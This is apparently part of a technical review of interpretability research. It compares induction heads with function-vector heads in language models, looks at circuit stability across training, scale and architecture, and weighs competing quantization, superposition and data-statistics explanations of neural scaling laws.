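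They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task. To find function-vector heads, they averaged each head's activity over normal prompts for a task such as giving antonyms. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer demonstrated the task, and inserted the head's average activity. The head's score is the resulting rise in the probability of the right answer. If that probability goes from 5% to 12%, the score is 0.07.

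Few heads ranked in the top 2% for both induction and function-vector scores. Seven models had none, and in the others they made up 5–15% of the top induction heads. But the two scores were related, since in most models the top function-vector heads were at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. Ablating induction heads can therefore also remove heads that encode the task. To prevent this, Yin and Steinhardt ran a second set of ablations that spared heads in the top 2% for the other score.

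| Heads removed | Few-shot accuracy | Token-loss difference |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads, sparing the top function-vector heads | About the same effect as random heads in models above 1 billion parameters | The larger effect in models above 345 million parameters |
| Function-vector heads, sparing the top induction heads | A large drop | The smaller effect in models above 345 million parameters |

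For few-shot accuracy, the two types of head mattered about equally in the smallest model, and the gap between them widened as models grew. For token-loss difference, the gap shrank with size, and in the smallest models removing either type did little more than removing random heads. This is surprising because Olsson and colleagues' strongest ablation results came from small models. The two projects used different models and removed heads in different ways, so it is hard to say why they disagree.

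The levels had therefore seemed to agree only because two measurements had the same name. Induction heads helped explain why loss falls over a long text, and researchers took this to explain few-shot task scores too.

The comparison favours function-vector heads in one respect, because Yin and Steinhardt selected them by their effect on answers to few-shot tasks but selected induction heads by where they attend in random text. This makes it less surprising that function-vector heads also matter in the ablations. However, Yin and Steinhardt used 26 tasks to select the function-vector heads and 19 others to test them, so these heads matter beyond the tasks used to select them.

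In Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, after about 2 billion tokens, and few-shot accuracy began to rise at about the same time. Function-vector heads appeared only at around step 16,000, or 34 billion tokens. Timing alone would have wrongly suggested that few-shot accuracy depends mainly on induction heads. Many function-vector heads had started as induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction is a simpler method that helps a model learn the function-vector method. The heads may instead do both jobs, but that would not easily explain why function-vector heads with low induction scores matter so much.

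### Tests of the distinction since then

*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) finds the same split in an ordinary model, a model that gained layers during training ("grown"), and a model that runs the same layers repeatedly ("looped"). Removing function-vector heads hurt few-shot accuracy more, while removing induction heads hurt token-loss difference more. When the researchers removed a larger share of heads, the grown and looped models depended on induction heads more than the ordinary model did.

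The paper also measured how much harm each ablation did at each position in the text. Apart from the first few tokens, removing function-vector heads did more harm early on, while removing induction heads did more harm later. This helps explain the split. If an ablation raises the loss by 0.3 nats at both the 50th and the 500th token, token-loss difference stays the same even though the model performs worse. If it raises the loss by 0.05 nats at the 50th token and 0.25 at the 500th, the measure falls by 0.2.

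"Function-vector head" may be too broad a category. According to *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026), some of these heads write the answer that the examples call for and others work against it. Removing one group had the opposite effect on accuracy to removing the other in all six combinations of three Pythia models and two kinds of rule. An ablation that removes both groups measures only their net effect, so it can understate the effect of each.

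Induction heads remain essential for some tasks. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), models had to learn the structure of artificial token sequences from the sequences themselves. Removing all induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance performance. A 3-billion-parameter model did much worse but stayed above chance. Removing random heads had little effect on any of the models. Claims about which heads in-context learning depends on should therefore specify the task. *From Copying to Composition* (2026) similarly concludes that in-context learning consists of several capabilities that models develop at different times.

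Yin and Steinhardt proposed removing induction heads during training to see whether function-vector heads would still develop. The results in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) suggest that removing them would be difficult. When researchers reset every head with a strong induction pattern, the model formed more induction heads than it would have without the resets. When they penalised the pattern during training, some models still learned to copy by reading the information from neighbouring positions, which a search for the usual attention pattern would have missed.

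### Changing heads in a stable algorithm

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), Tigges, Hanna and colleagues followed circuits through 300 billion tokens of training in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They used four simple tasks, including indirect object identification, in which the model must choose between names such as Mary and John. At each checkpoint, they searched for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

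The types of attention head studied appeared after similar amounts of training in models of different sizes. Induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens, and name movers, which copy the right name to the output, after 2 to 8 billion. But the heads that performed a given function could change during training. In Pythia-160M, head 6 in layer 4 became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and stopped being one at 30 billion. Another head specialised in producing the next item of a sequence, such as "Friday" after "Thursday". It lost this function late in training, just as a head in the last layer took it up, and the model's performance hardly changed.

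To test whether the algorithm had also changed, Tigges and colleagues measured how far the models still relied on the three steps known from GPT-2 small: detecting the repeated name, steering the name movers away from it, and producing the other name. The last step also includes copy-suppression heads, which lower the logits of words that have already occurred. At each checkpoint, they identified the relevant heads again, then divided the effect of removing those heads' contribution by the effect of removing every head that could have influenced the same step. These shares generally stayed above 50%, and above 70% for the final step, in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, whereas a move to a different method should have lowered them.

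This is good evidence that the main method lasted. But a share of 50% means other heads could still contribute a great deal, and some details differed between models. The larger models' circuits had heads specialised in detecting duplicate tokens, but Pythia-160M's did not. Copy-suppression heads helped the Pythia models by lowering the score of the wrong name, but hindered GPT-2 small by lowering the score of the right one.

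Larger models also tended to have larger circuits. The correlation between model size and the number of components in the circuit was 0.9 for one task, 0.72 for two others and 0.6 for the fourth. If each correlation covers the six Pythia sizes from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, only the correlation of 0.9 is significant at the 5% level.

All the tasks were easy enough for small models, and harder tasks may allow a wider choice of algorithms. The Pythia models also share their training data, which could explain why the same types of head appear at the same time. Olsson and colleagues' models provide some independent support, because they acquired induction heads after a similar number of tokens despite being trained on different data.

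### How many heads make up a circuit

Xu found small induction circuits of 3 to 6 heads in models with 124 million to 1 billion active parameters. Active parameters are those a model uses for a given token; the largest model has 7 billion parameters in total. When circuits for other abilities are included, the range is 3 to 11 heads. To find an induction circuit, Xu selected heads whose attention to the token after the earlier A was at least 50 times what it would be if attention were spread evenly. Xu then removed these heads together, again using random heads as a control.

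The number of heads that pass depends on the cutoff. In Pythia-1B, three heads pass at a cutoff of 50 times, six at 30 times and 11 at 10 times. The models also did badly on the test, which used 2,000 texts in which a random pair of tokens, A and B, appears once before A returns. Among the three largest models, the best had a baseline accuracy of 4.8% and the worst had 1%, or about 20 correct answers. Removing a few heads can eliminate 20 correct answers even if those heads account for little of the model's general ability to copy.

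The range of sizes is also narrower in attention heads than in parameters. Pythia-1B has more than six times as many parameters as Pythia-160M but fewer attention heads (128 compared with 144), because its heads are wider. Finding that a circuit has only a handful of heads in both models is therefore weak evidence about models with thousands of heads.

### Does grouped-query attention concentrate circuits?

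A model's architecture may affect its circuits more than its size does. In ordinary multi-head attention, every head has its own query, key and value. Grouped-query attention saves memory by letting several query heads share a key and a value. Qwen2.5-1.5B, for instance, has 12 query heads in each layer but only two sets of keys and values, so six query heads share each set. Venkatesh (2026) argues in *Architecture, Not Scale* that this sharing concentrates circuits in fewer places.

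The study compared three Pythia models, which use ordinary attention, with three Qwen2.5 models, which use the grouped kind. Venkatesh removed heads one by one, the most damaging first, and counted how many removals it took to do 80% of the possible damage. The factual questions in this table are ones that all the models in a family could answer:

| Model | Indirect objects | Induction | Factual recall |
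|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | over 20 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

Size alone can't explain this pattern, since induction takes far fewer removals in the largest Qwen model than in a Pythia model one-fifth as large. But Venkatesh acknowledges that the families differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe as well as attention. The factual test also used unfinished sentences for Pythia and questions for Qwen. Although the comparison covers six models, it includes only one family for each kind of attention.

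A "head" may also mean something different in Qwen than in Pythia. Venkatesh's explanation is that removing one shared value disrupts every query head that uses it. If the Qwen counts come from removing shared values, each removal affects six or seven query heads. Six removals in Qwen2.5-1.5B could then disable up to 36 query heads, more than the 22 in Pythia-1.4B, and induction would no longer appear more concentrated in Qwen.

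In the two larger Qwen models, removing attention from layer 0, the first layer, cut factual recall accuracy by 97.2% (1.5B) and 92.8% (7B). Every later layer builds on the output of the first, so this may damage the model's processing of text in general. The most important head for indirect objects was also in layer 0 in both models. General damage would explain this at least as well as two separate circuits that both start in layer 0. Venkatesh found that removing heads in other layers did no comparable harm, but that would be expected whether layer 0 contains a specialised circuit or all later processing depends on it. Measuring the loss on ordinary text after the same ablation would help separate these explanations. If the loss rose sharply, the ablation would provide little evidence about where the model recalls facts.

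The paper also reports some results inconsistently. The text attributes the drops of 97.2% and 92.8% to removing a single shared head, but a table attributes them to all the attention heads in layer 0. For factual recall in Qwen2.5-0.5B, the results table gives one removal, while the text gives eight. Venkatesh claims a sudden transition between the 0.5B and 1.5B models, from a circuit that takes eight removals to one that takes a single removal. If the table is right, the number of removals does not change, although the most important head still moves from layer 4 to layer 0.

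Pythia's circuits are not always spread out either. When Venkatesh tested Pythia-6.9B on all the facts it knew, rather than only those the smaller models also knew, the count fell from 93 to 4. Venkatesh reports no measurable induction circuit in Pythia-160M. Yet *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports an induction score of 0.978 for that model's top head, compared with about 0.011 for a random head, and removing the top head reduced copying significantly more than removing random heads did. Venkatesh's test, like Xu's, used a single repeated pair of tokens, which may be too weak a cue for a small model.

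Better-controlled evidence that architecture can affect concentration comes from a different architectural change. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) adds a dedicated copying part to 1.7-billion-parameter models. These models copied better than ordinary models of the same size and had 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15. A similar test of Venkatesh's hypothesis would train two models on the same data with the same recipe, one with ordinary attention and one with grouped-query attention, and count the affected query heads in each.

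### What can carry over to another model

Trott argues that researchers have no agreed way to decide which models a finding applies to. A model is the product of an architecture, starting weights and training text, and nobody knows what a representative sample of such combinations would look like. Trott therefore proposes that researchers specify how components in two models are supposed to match. The components might have the same function, develop at the same time, occupy similar positions, connect to other components in the same way, or correspond to similar geometric structures in the weights or activity.

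Trott followed heads that attend to the previous token in four sizes of Pythia model, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with nine training runs per size, each from a different random seed. These heads appeared at around step 1,000 in all four sizes. A curve based only on the training step accounted for 95% of the variation in the strongest head's attention to the previous token. Larger models developed the pattern somewhat earlier and more strongly. The heads' positions varied much more than their timing, both between seeds and between sizes. All these models had the same training data, so the result supports predictions about another Pythia run better than predictions about a model trained on different text.

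Trott considers induction heads good candidates for generalisation because copying what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token directly helps predict text. The evidence supports this for the heads' function, since researchers have found heads that pass the test in many model families. The evidence is weaker for how the heads connect to other components, because some induction heads in GPT-2 seem to be connected differently and penalised models learned another way to copy.

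A function can also persist in larger models while its importance changes. Large models still have induction heads, but removing them hardly affects few-shot accuracy as long as the function-vector heads remain. A model's response to interference can also depend on its size. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) studies which training examples give rise to induction heads. In one of its experiments, the heads' induction scores mostly moved in the same direction in Pythia-14M, while in Pythia-160M some heads weakened and others grew stronger.

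A developer who wants to rely on an induction-head finding in a new model should therefore repeat two tests. The first is to run the model on repeated random tokens, which shows whether it has induction heads and where they are. The second is to remove those heads and compare the effect with that of removing random heads from the same layers, which shows how much they matter for the task score or loss the developer cares about. The first test takes only a few runs of the model and no circuit search, but it can't replace the second.

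## Whether internal structure explains scaling laws

Induction heads form within a short stretch of training, yet average loss falls smoothly across a series of increasingly large models. The loss law describes this trend with fitted constants, but it doesn't explain why the curve is a power law or what sets its exponents. Some researchers try to derive both from the internal structure that individual models learn, while others derive them from the training text without referring to components.

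### Skills learned whole

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, assume that predicting text takes a very large number of separate skills, which they call quanta. A quantum might be a single fact, or a procedure such as continuing a numbered list. They also assume that a network has either learned a quantum or not, that networks learn the most frequently needed quanta first, and that the frequencies follow a power law. If every token depends on one quantum, the share of tokens that depend on the k-th most common one is

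p_k = k^(−(1+α))/ζ(1+α),

where ζ(1+α) is the constant that makes the shares add up to 1.

Suppose that the loss on a token is b before the network learns the relevant quantum and a afterwards. A network with the n most common quanta then has an average loss of

L = a + (b − a) · Σ p_k (over all k > n) ≈ a + (b − a)/(α · ζ(1+α)) · n^(−α).

The last step replaces the sum with an integral, which lowers the magnitude of the exponent by one. So if frequencies fall as k^(−(1+α)), the excess loss falls as n^(−α).

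With α = 1, a = 1 nat and b = 3 nats, the most common quantum covers 61% of tokens and the second most common covers 15%. Once the network has learned ten quanta, 5.8% of tokens still depend on a quantum it hasn't learned, so the loss is 1.116 nats. After a hundred quanta, that share is 0.6% and the loss is 1.012 nats. Learning the eleventh quantum lowers the average loss by only 0.01 nats, although the loss on the tokens that depend on it falls by 2 nats at once.

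If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to model size N, and the excess loss falls as N^(−α). For data, suppose a network needs τ examples of a quantum to learn it. The rarest quantum it learns from D tokens then satisfies D · p_n = τ. n therefore grows as D^(1/(1+α)) and the excess loss falls as D^(−α/(1+α)), so the exponent for data should be smaller than the one for size.

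For the size exponent of 0.339 in the original Chinchilla fit, Michaud and colleagues' prediction gives a data exponent of 0.253, not far from the reported 0.285. They noted that the fitted exponents were slightly closer to their prediction than to being equal. In the later refit, the exponents are closer to being equal. The size exponent is 0.348, which gives a predicted data exponent of 0.258, but the estimate is 0.366, more than four standard errors higher.

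*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantization model usually underestimates the scaling exponent for training steps. Its own "Domino model", in which networks learn skills one after another, predicts equal exponents for steps and model size, which seems closer to published results. Both models keep the idea of discrete skills, so this evidence counts mainly against the quantization model's assumption about how fast networks learn each skill.

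### The search for quanta in Pythia

Michaud and colleagues first built a task that has the assumed structure. A small network receives 100 random bits and a code for one of 500 subtasks, and must decide whether the number of ones among the three bits assigned to that subtask is odd or even. The subtask frequencies follow a power law. Loss on a single subtask stayed flat and then dropped, while the average over all subtasks fell smoothly as a power law, so a smooth scaling law can arise from many abrupt improvements, at least on data designed to have this structure.

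The results for ordinary text are less clear. Across about ten million tokens, the loss of Pythia models dropped sharply at one model size for some tokens, but more typically it improved at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that most tokens depend on many quanta, which the models acquire at different sizes. This makes it hard to refute the claim that models learn in discrete steps, because enough small steps can add up to any smooth improvement. The researchers concede that a smooth underlying process might be the simpler explanation. The sharp drops are also uncertain, because the comparison did not include repeated training runs with different random seeds.

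To find individual quanta, the researchers grouped tokens with similar gradients. The gradient for a token shows how the loss on that token would respond to a small change in each weight. If a network uses the same internal part for two predictions, their gradients should be similar. The researchers calculated gradients for 10,000 tokens in the smallest model, which has 19 million parameters outside its embeddings. They left out tokens that the model could have copied from an earlier repetition, because these are very common and clustered badly. Many of the 400 groups made sense, including one for continuing number sequences, though most groups involved predicting the same token each time.

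The researchers used the group sizes as a test. Loss across the Pythia models fell with an exponent of 0.083, so the k-th largest group's size should be proportional to k^(−1.08). The measured slope was −1.24, and the researchers estimated their method's uncertainty at 0.2 or more. When they applied the method to the parity task, where the true slope is −1.4, it gave about −1.1.

The target of −1.08 is also doubtful. The exponent of 0.083 seems to describe the loss itself, while the theory concerns the excess loss above the lowest possible value. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, show that leaving out this lowest value can reduce a fitted exponent by more than half. If the true exponent were 0.35, as in the Chinchilla refit, the expected slope would be −1.35, and the measured −1.24 would fit that as well. Halving the excess loss takes about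 4,200 times as many quanta with an exponent of 0.083, but only about seven times as many with 0.35.

The clustering covered only tokens with a loss below 0.1 nats, which contribute little to the loss curve because most of the average loss comes from tokens with losses of 5 to 10 bits. The clustering also used a single model, so it could not test whether larger models keep the same quanta and add rarer ones.

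Another way to test the theory is to estimate the frequencies without a network. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) does this with published measurements of how information accumulates over a text. The quantization model then gives exponents of 0.25 for model size and 0.2 for data, both well below the refitted Chinchilla values. The paper concludes that theoretical derivations probably cannot explain the full variety of measured exponents.

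### Superposition and width

The quantization model leaves out how skills fit into a network's vectors. A transformer's width m is the number of dimensions in the vector at each position. It is typically a few thousand at most, while the vocabulary alone has tens of thousands of tokens. In superposition, a model represents more features than it has dimensions. At most m directions can be at right angles to one another, so any further features must overlap with existing ones. An active feature then produces a weak false signal, called interference, for the features it overlaps with.

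For ν vectors of length 1 in m dimensions, the largest squared overlap between any two is at least

(ν − m)/(m(ν − 1)).

Three features in a plane interfere least when they are 120 degrees apart, which gives a squared overlap of 1/4. For 50,000 features, the lower bound on squared overlap is 0.00098 at a width of 1,000 and 0.00048 at a width of 2,000. When features far outnumber dimensions, the bound is close to 1/m, where m is the width, so doubling the width about halves the minimum interference.

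Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) used a toy model in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* to connect interference with loss. The model compresses 10,240 features, each active with some probability, into m numbers and then reconstructs them. The loss is the squared error of the reconstruction. They controlled superposition through weight decay, a training setting that normally shrinks the weights. Positive decay made the network drop rare features, while negative decay kept every feature's vector close to length 1.

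With weak superposition, the network represents roughly the m most common features and ignores the rest. The loss is proportional to the total frequency of the ignored features, the same sum as in the quantization model. The loss follows a power law only if the frequencies do. If the frequency of the k-th most common feature falls as k^(−(1+α)), the loss falls as m^(−α).

With strong superposition, every feature has a direction and the errors come from interference. Squared overlaps fall as 1/m, so the loss should too, regardless of how frequent each feature is. In the toy model, the fitted exponents were 1.01 when frequencies declined exponentially, 1.0 when they followed a power law and 0.89 when they declined linearly. But when frequencies are very uneven, rare features crowd together, and the exponent rises to roughly 2α once α is above about 0.5. Liu and colleagues found this rule by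 observation and could explain only its two extremes.

### The test on open language models

To test the prediction on real models, Liu and colleagues treated tokens as features. In its last step, a language model compares its final vector with a stored vector for each token. In the OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia families, the average squared overlap between these stored vectors fell roughly as 1/m, and the part of the loss that depends on size fell as m^(−0.91 ± 0.04). For the Chinchilla models, they multiplied the exponent relating parameter count to m (2.52) by the refitted exponent relating loss to parameter count (about 0.35), which gave 0.88.

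The overlap result is weaker evidence than it seems, because two random directions in m dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/m. The stored vectors would therefore show the same trend if training had only scattered them at random. The trend in the loss is hard to attribute to width, because wider models in these families generally also have more layers. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) adds that the measurements support one interpretation of the model's last step but don't identify what drives the loss in the rest of the network.

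Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, give depth a separate term:

L = c₁/τ^(1/3) + c₂/m + c₃/ℓ + L₀.

Here τ is training time weighted by the learning rate, ℓ is the number of layers, and L₀ is the lowest possible loss. The depth term assumes that many layers do similar work, so their errors partly average out. If width and depth grow in proportion, N grows as m³ and the loss falls as N^(−1/3). If all the training text is fresh, the data exponent is also about 1/3. Both refitted Chinchilla exponents are within two standard errors of 1/3.

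Liu and Gore's theory is bolder than the quantization model because it fixes the exponents and lets only the coefficients depend on the data and architecture. But the evidence for separate width and depth terms is limited. For the Pythia family, they fitted three constants to six models. In the Farseer family, width and depth are exactly proportional, so fitting cannot separate the two terms. Liu and Gore present the fixed exponents as a hypothesis that needs more verification.

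### Where the two accounts differ

| | Quantization model | Strong superposition |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on one token as models grow | Drops suddenly if the token depends on one quantum | Should fall gradually as interference shrinks |
| A different distribution of skills or features | Changes the exponent | Mostly changes the coefficient |
| A wider model with the same number of parameters | No effect if the number of quanta stays the same | Less interference, though having fewer layers may cancel the gain |

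The gradual improvement on most Pythia tokens is easier to explain with superposition. Induction heads support the quantization model for at least one skill, and they form at similar times across model sizes, as one would expect of a very common quantum. A network could both learn circuits suddenly and store features in superposition, so each account may explain part of the loss.

Word frequencies seem to offer a cleaner comparison. Liu and colleagues found that token frequencies fall approximately as 1/k, so α is close to zero. The loss should then hardly improve with width under weak superposition, but fall as 1/m under strong superposition. The measured exponent of 0.91 clearly favours strong superposition, if tokens are the right features. This result doesn't refute the quantization model, because quanta are skills, and their frequencies need not match those of tokens.

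### Deriving the curve from the data

A third group of theories does not refer to features or skills inside the model. *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) assumes that the data lie on a d-dimensional surface and that the network approximates a smooth function on it. A network with N parameters can divide the surface into about N regions, whose width shrinks as N^(−1/d). A linear approximation within a region has an error proportional to the width squared, so the squared error falls as N^(−4/d). An exponent of 0.35 would require a surface with 11 or 12 dimensions, and an exponent of 0.083 would require 48. Text consists of discrete tokens, so it is unclear what the smooth surface would be.

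*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021) extends this idea to the amount of data. It reports that merging a task's classes into broader ones did not change the data exponent. This suggests that networks learn the structure of the inputs more than the details of the task. *Scaling Laws are Redundancy Laws* (2025) derives the exponent from how much of the variation in the data is redundant.

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, make a sharper prediction for data. They use two properties of text. The uncertainty about the next token falls towards its limit as n^(−γ) when the reader sees n earlier tokens, and the correlation between tokens n places apart falls as n^(−β). In a sample of P tokens, random noise in these correlations is about P^(−1/2). The model can therefore use correlations up to the distance at which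 n^(−β) equals P^(−1/2), which is n = P^(1/(2β)). Putting this distance into the formula for uncertainty gives an excess loss proportional to

P^(−γ/(2β)).

If γ is 0.3 and β is 0.75, a hundred times as much text lets the model use context about 22 times as long, and the excess loss falls by 60%.

Cagnetta and colleagues measured γ and β on children's stories and Wikipedia articles and trained GPT-2 and Llama-style models from scratch on the same text. The scaling exponents predicted from γ and β matched those of the trained models well, especially for models with long contexts. The researchers also examined the loss separately for each context length n. These loss curves differ widely, but they approximately coincided when the loss was rescaled by n^γ and the data by n^(−2β), as the theory predicts. This is a much stricter test than matching one slope, because the same two values must align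 a whole family of curves.

The theory still partly depends on the network. Its value of γ was estimated from the losses of trained models, because counting long sequences directly is infeasible. The theory also assumes that a model quickly learns to use all the context within its reach, which is expected to be false for shallow networks. Analysing the components of deep transformers might explain why they learn to do this quickly.

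Liu and Gore reply that text statistics predict data exponents of 0.14 to 0.19, which match early training, but that the exponent is closer to 1/3 later in training. They suggest that data statistics determine the exponent while a model's predictions are still spread over many tokens, and that their own mechanism determines it once the predictions become more confident.

### Experiments that change the data

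Changing the data and measuring the exponent is the most direct way to separate these accounts. Barkeshli and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on random walks through a network of about 8,000 points joined by 50,000 random links. All points have similar frequencies, and nothing in the data follows a power law. The loss still followed a power law, with average exponents of 1.03 for model size and 0.75 for data, and this fitted much better than an exponential curve. A power-law loss therefore does not require power-law frequencies, though they could still be the cause in language.

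In a second experiment, they trained transformers on progressively simpler text: ordinary text, text generated by small transformers, and text in which each token depends only on the one before. The exponent for model size changed steadily with the entropy of the text, while the data exponent stayed near 0.5. The change in the model-size exponent is a problem for the claim that data affect only the coefficients, and the data exponent does not match 1/3. Liu and Gore could answer that their theory applies only to text with confident predictions, and simplified text may not qualify. They would then need to specify in advance which text the theory covers.

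In the baseline toy model of *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026), which has no superposition, the exponent for training time depends on the statistics of both the inputs and the task. No experiment has yet varied the amount of superposition in a large language model while holding everything else fixed.

### Why matching the exponent is weak evidence

An exponent of about 0.35 for model size N is compatible with skill frequencies that fall as k^(−1.35), with a data surface of 11 or 12 dimensions, and, within the error, with interference plus averaging over layers. Using width m instead doesn't distinguish these explanations, because N^(−0.35) and m^(−0.88) are the same curve in Chinchilla models. Even an exponent of exactly 1 for width would not establish superposition, because Liu and colleagues cite another model that also gives 1/m, by averaging over many parts of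 a network that do the same task with independent noise. They argue that this model applies mainly to networks with more parameters than they need.

A mechanism can also lead to a useful formula without being correct. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses quanta to motivate a loss law for training repeatedly on the same text. Model size and unique text both limit how many skills a model can learn, so the benefit of a larger model depends on the amount of unique text. A smooth process with the same two limits could produce a similar law. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) makes the more general point that a scaling law may summarise empirical behaviour without giving a complete causal mechanism.

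Better tests would change the proposed cause directly. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* recommends testing whether interference from superposition predicts how the loss changes when width or feature statistics change. If the width term contributes 0.2 nats to the loss at a width of 1,000, doubling the width at the same depth should lower the loss by 0.1 nats. Researchers could also change the overlaps while keeping the width fixed. Liu and colleagues point to nGPT, an architecture that keeps its vectors at length 1 and trains faster, but it may train faster for reasons unrelated to superposition.

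To test the quantization model, researchers could change how often the training text requires one skill. Suppose a model normally learns the skill after a billion tokens. If learning time is inversely proportional to frequency, doubling the frequency should reduce this to 500 million tokens. In the parity task, learning time fell more slowly, as the frequency to the power −0.81, which would give 570 million. Researchers could repeat the training with several different seeds, and in most runs the loss on tokens that need the skill should drop suddenly near the predicted point.

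Researchers could use the groups of tokens found from gradients to run a test on components. They could ablate the weights with the largest gradients for one group, such as number sequences, and check whether this mainly reduces performance on new examples of that skill. They could then repeat the search in a larger model. If the quantization model is right, the larger model should have all the smaller model's skills, plus rarer ones.
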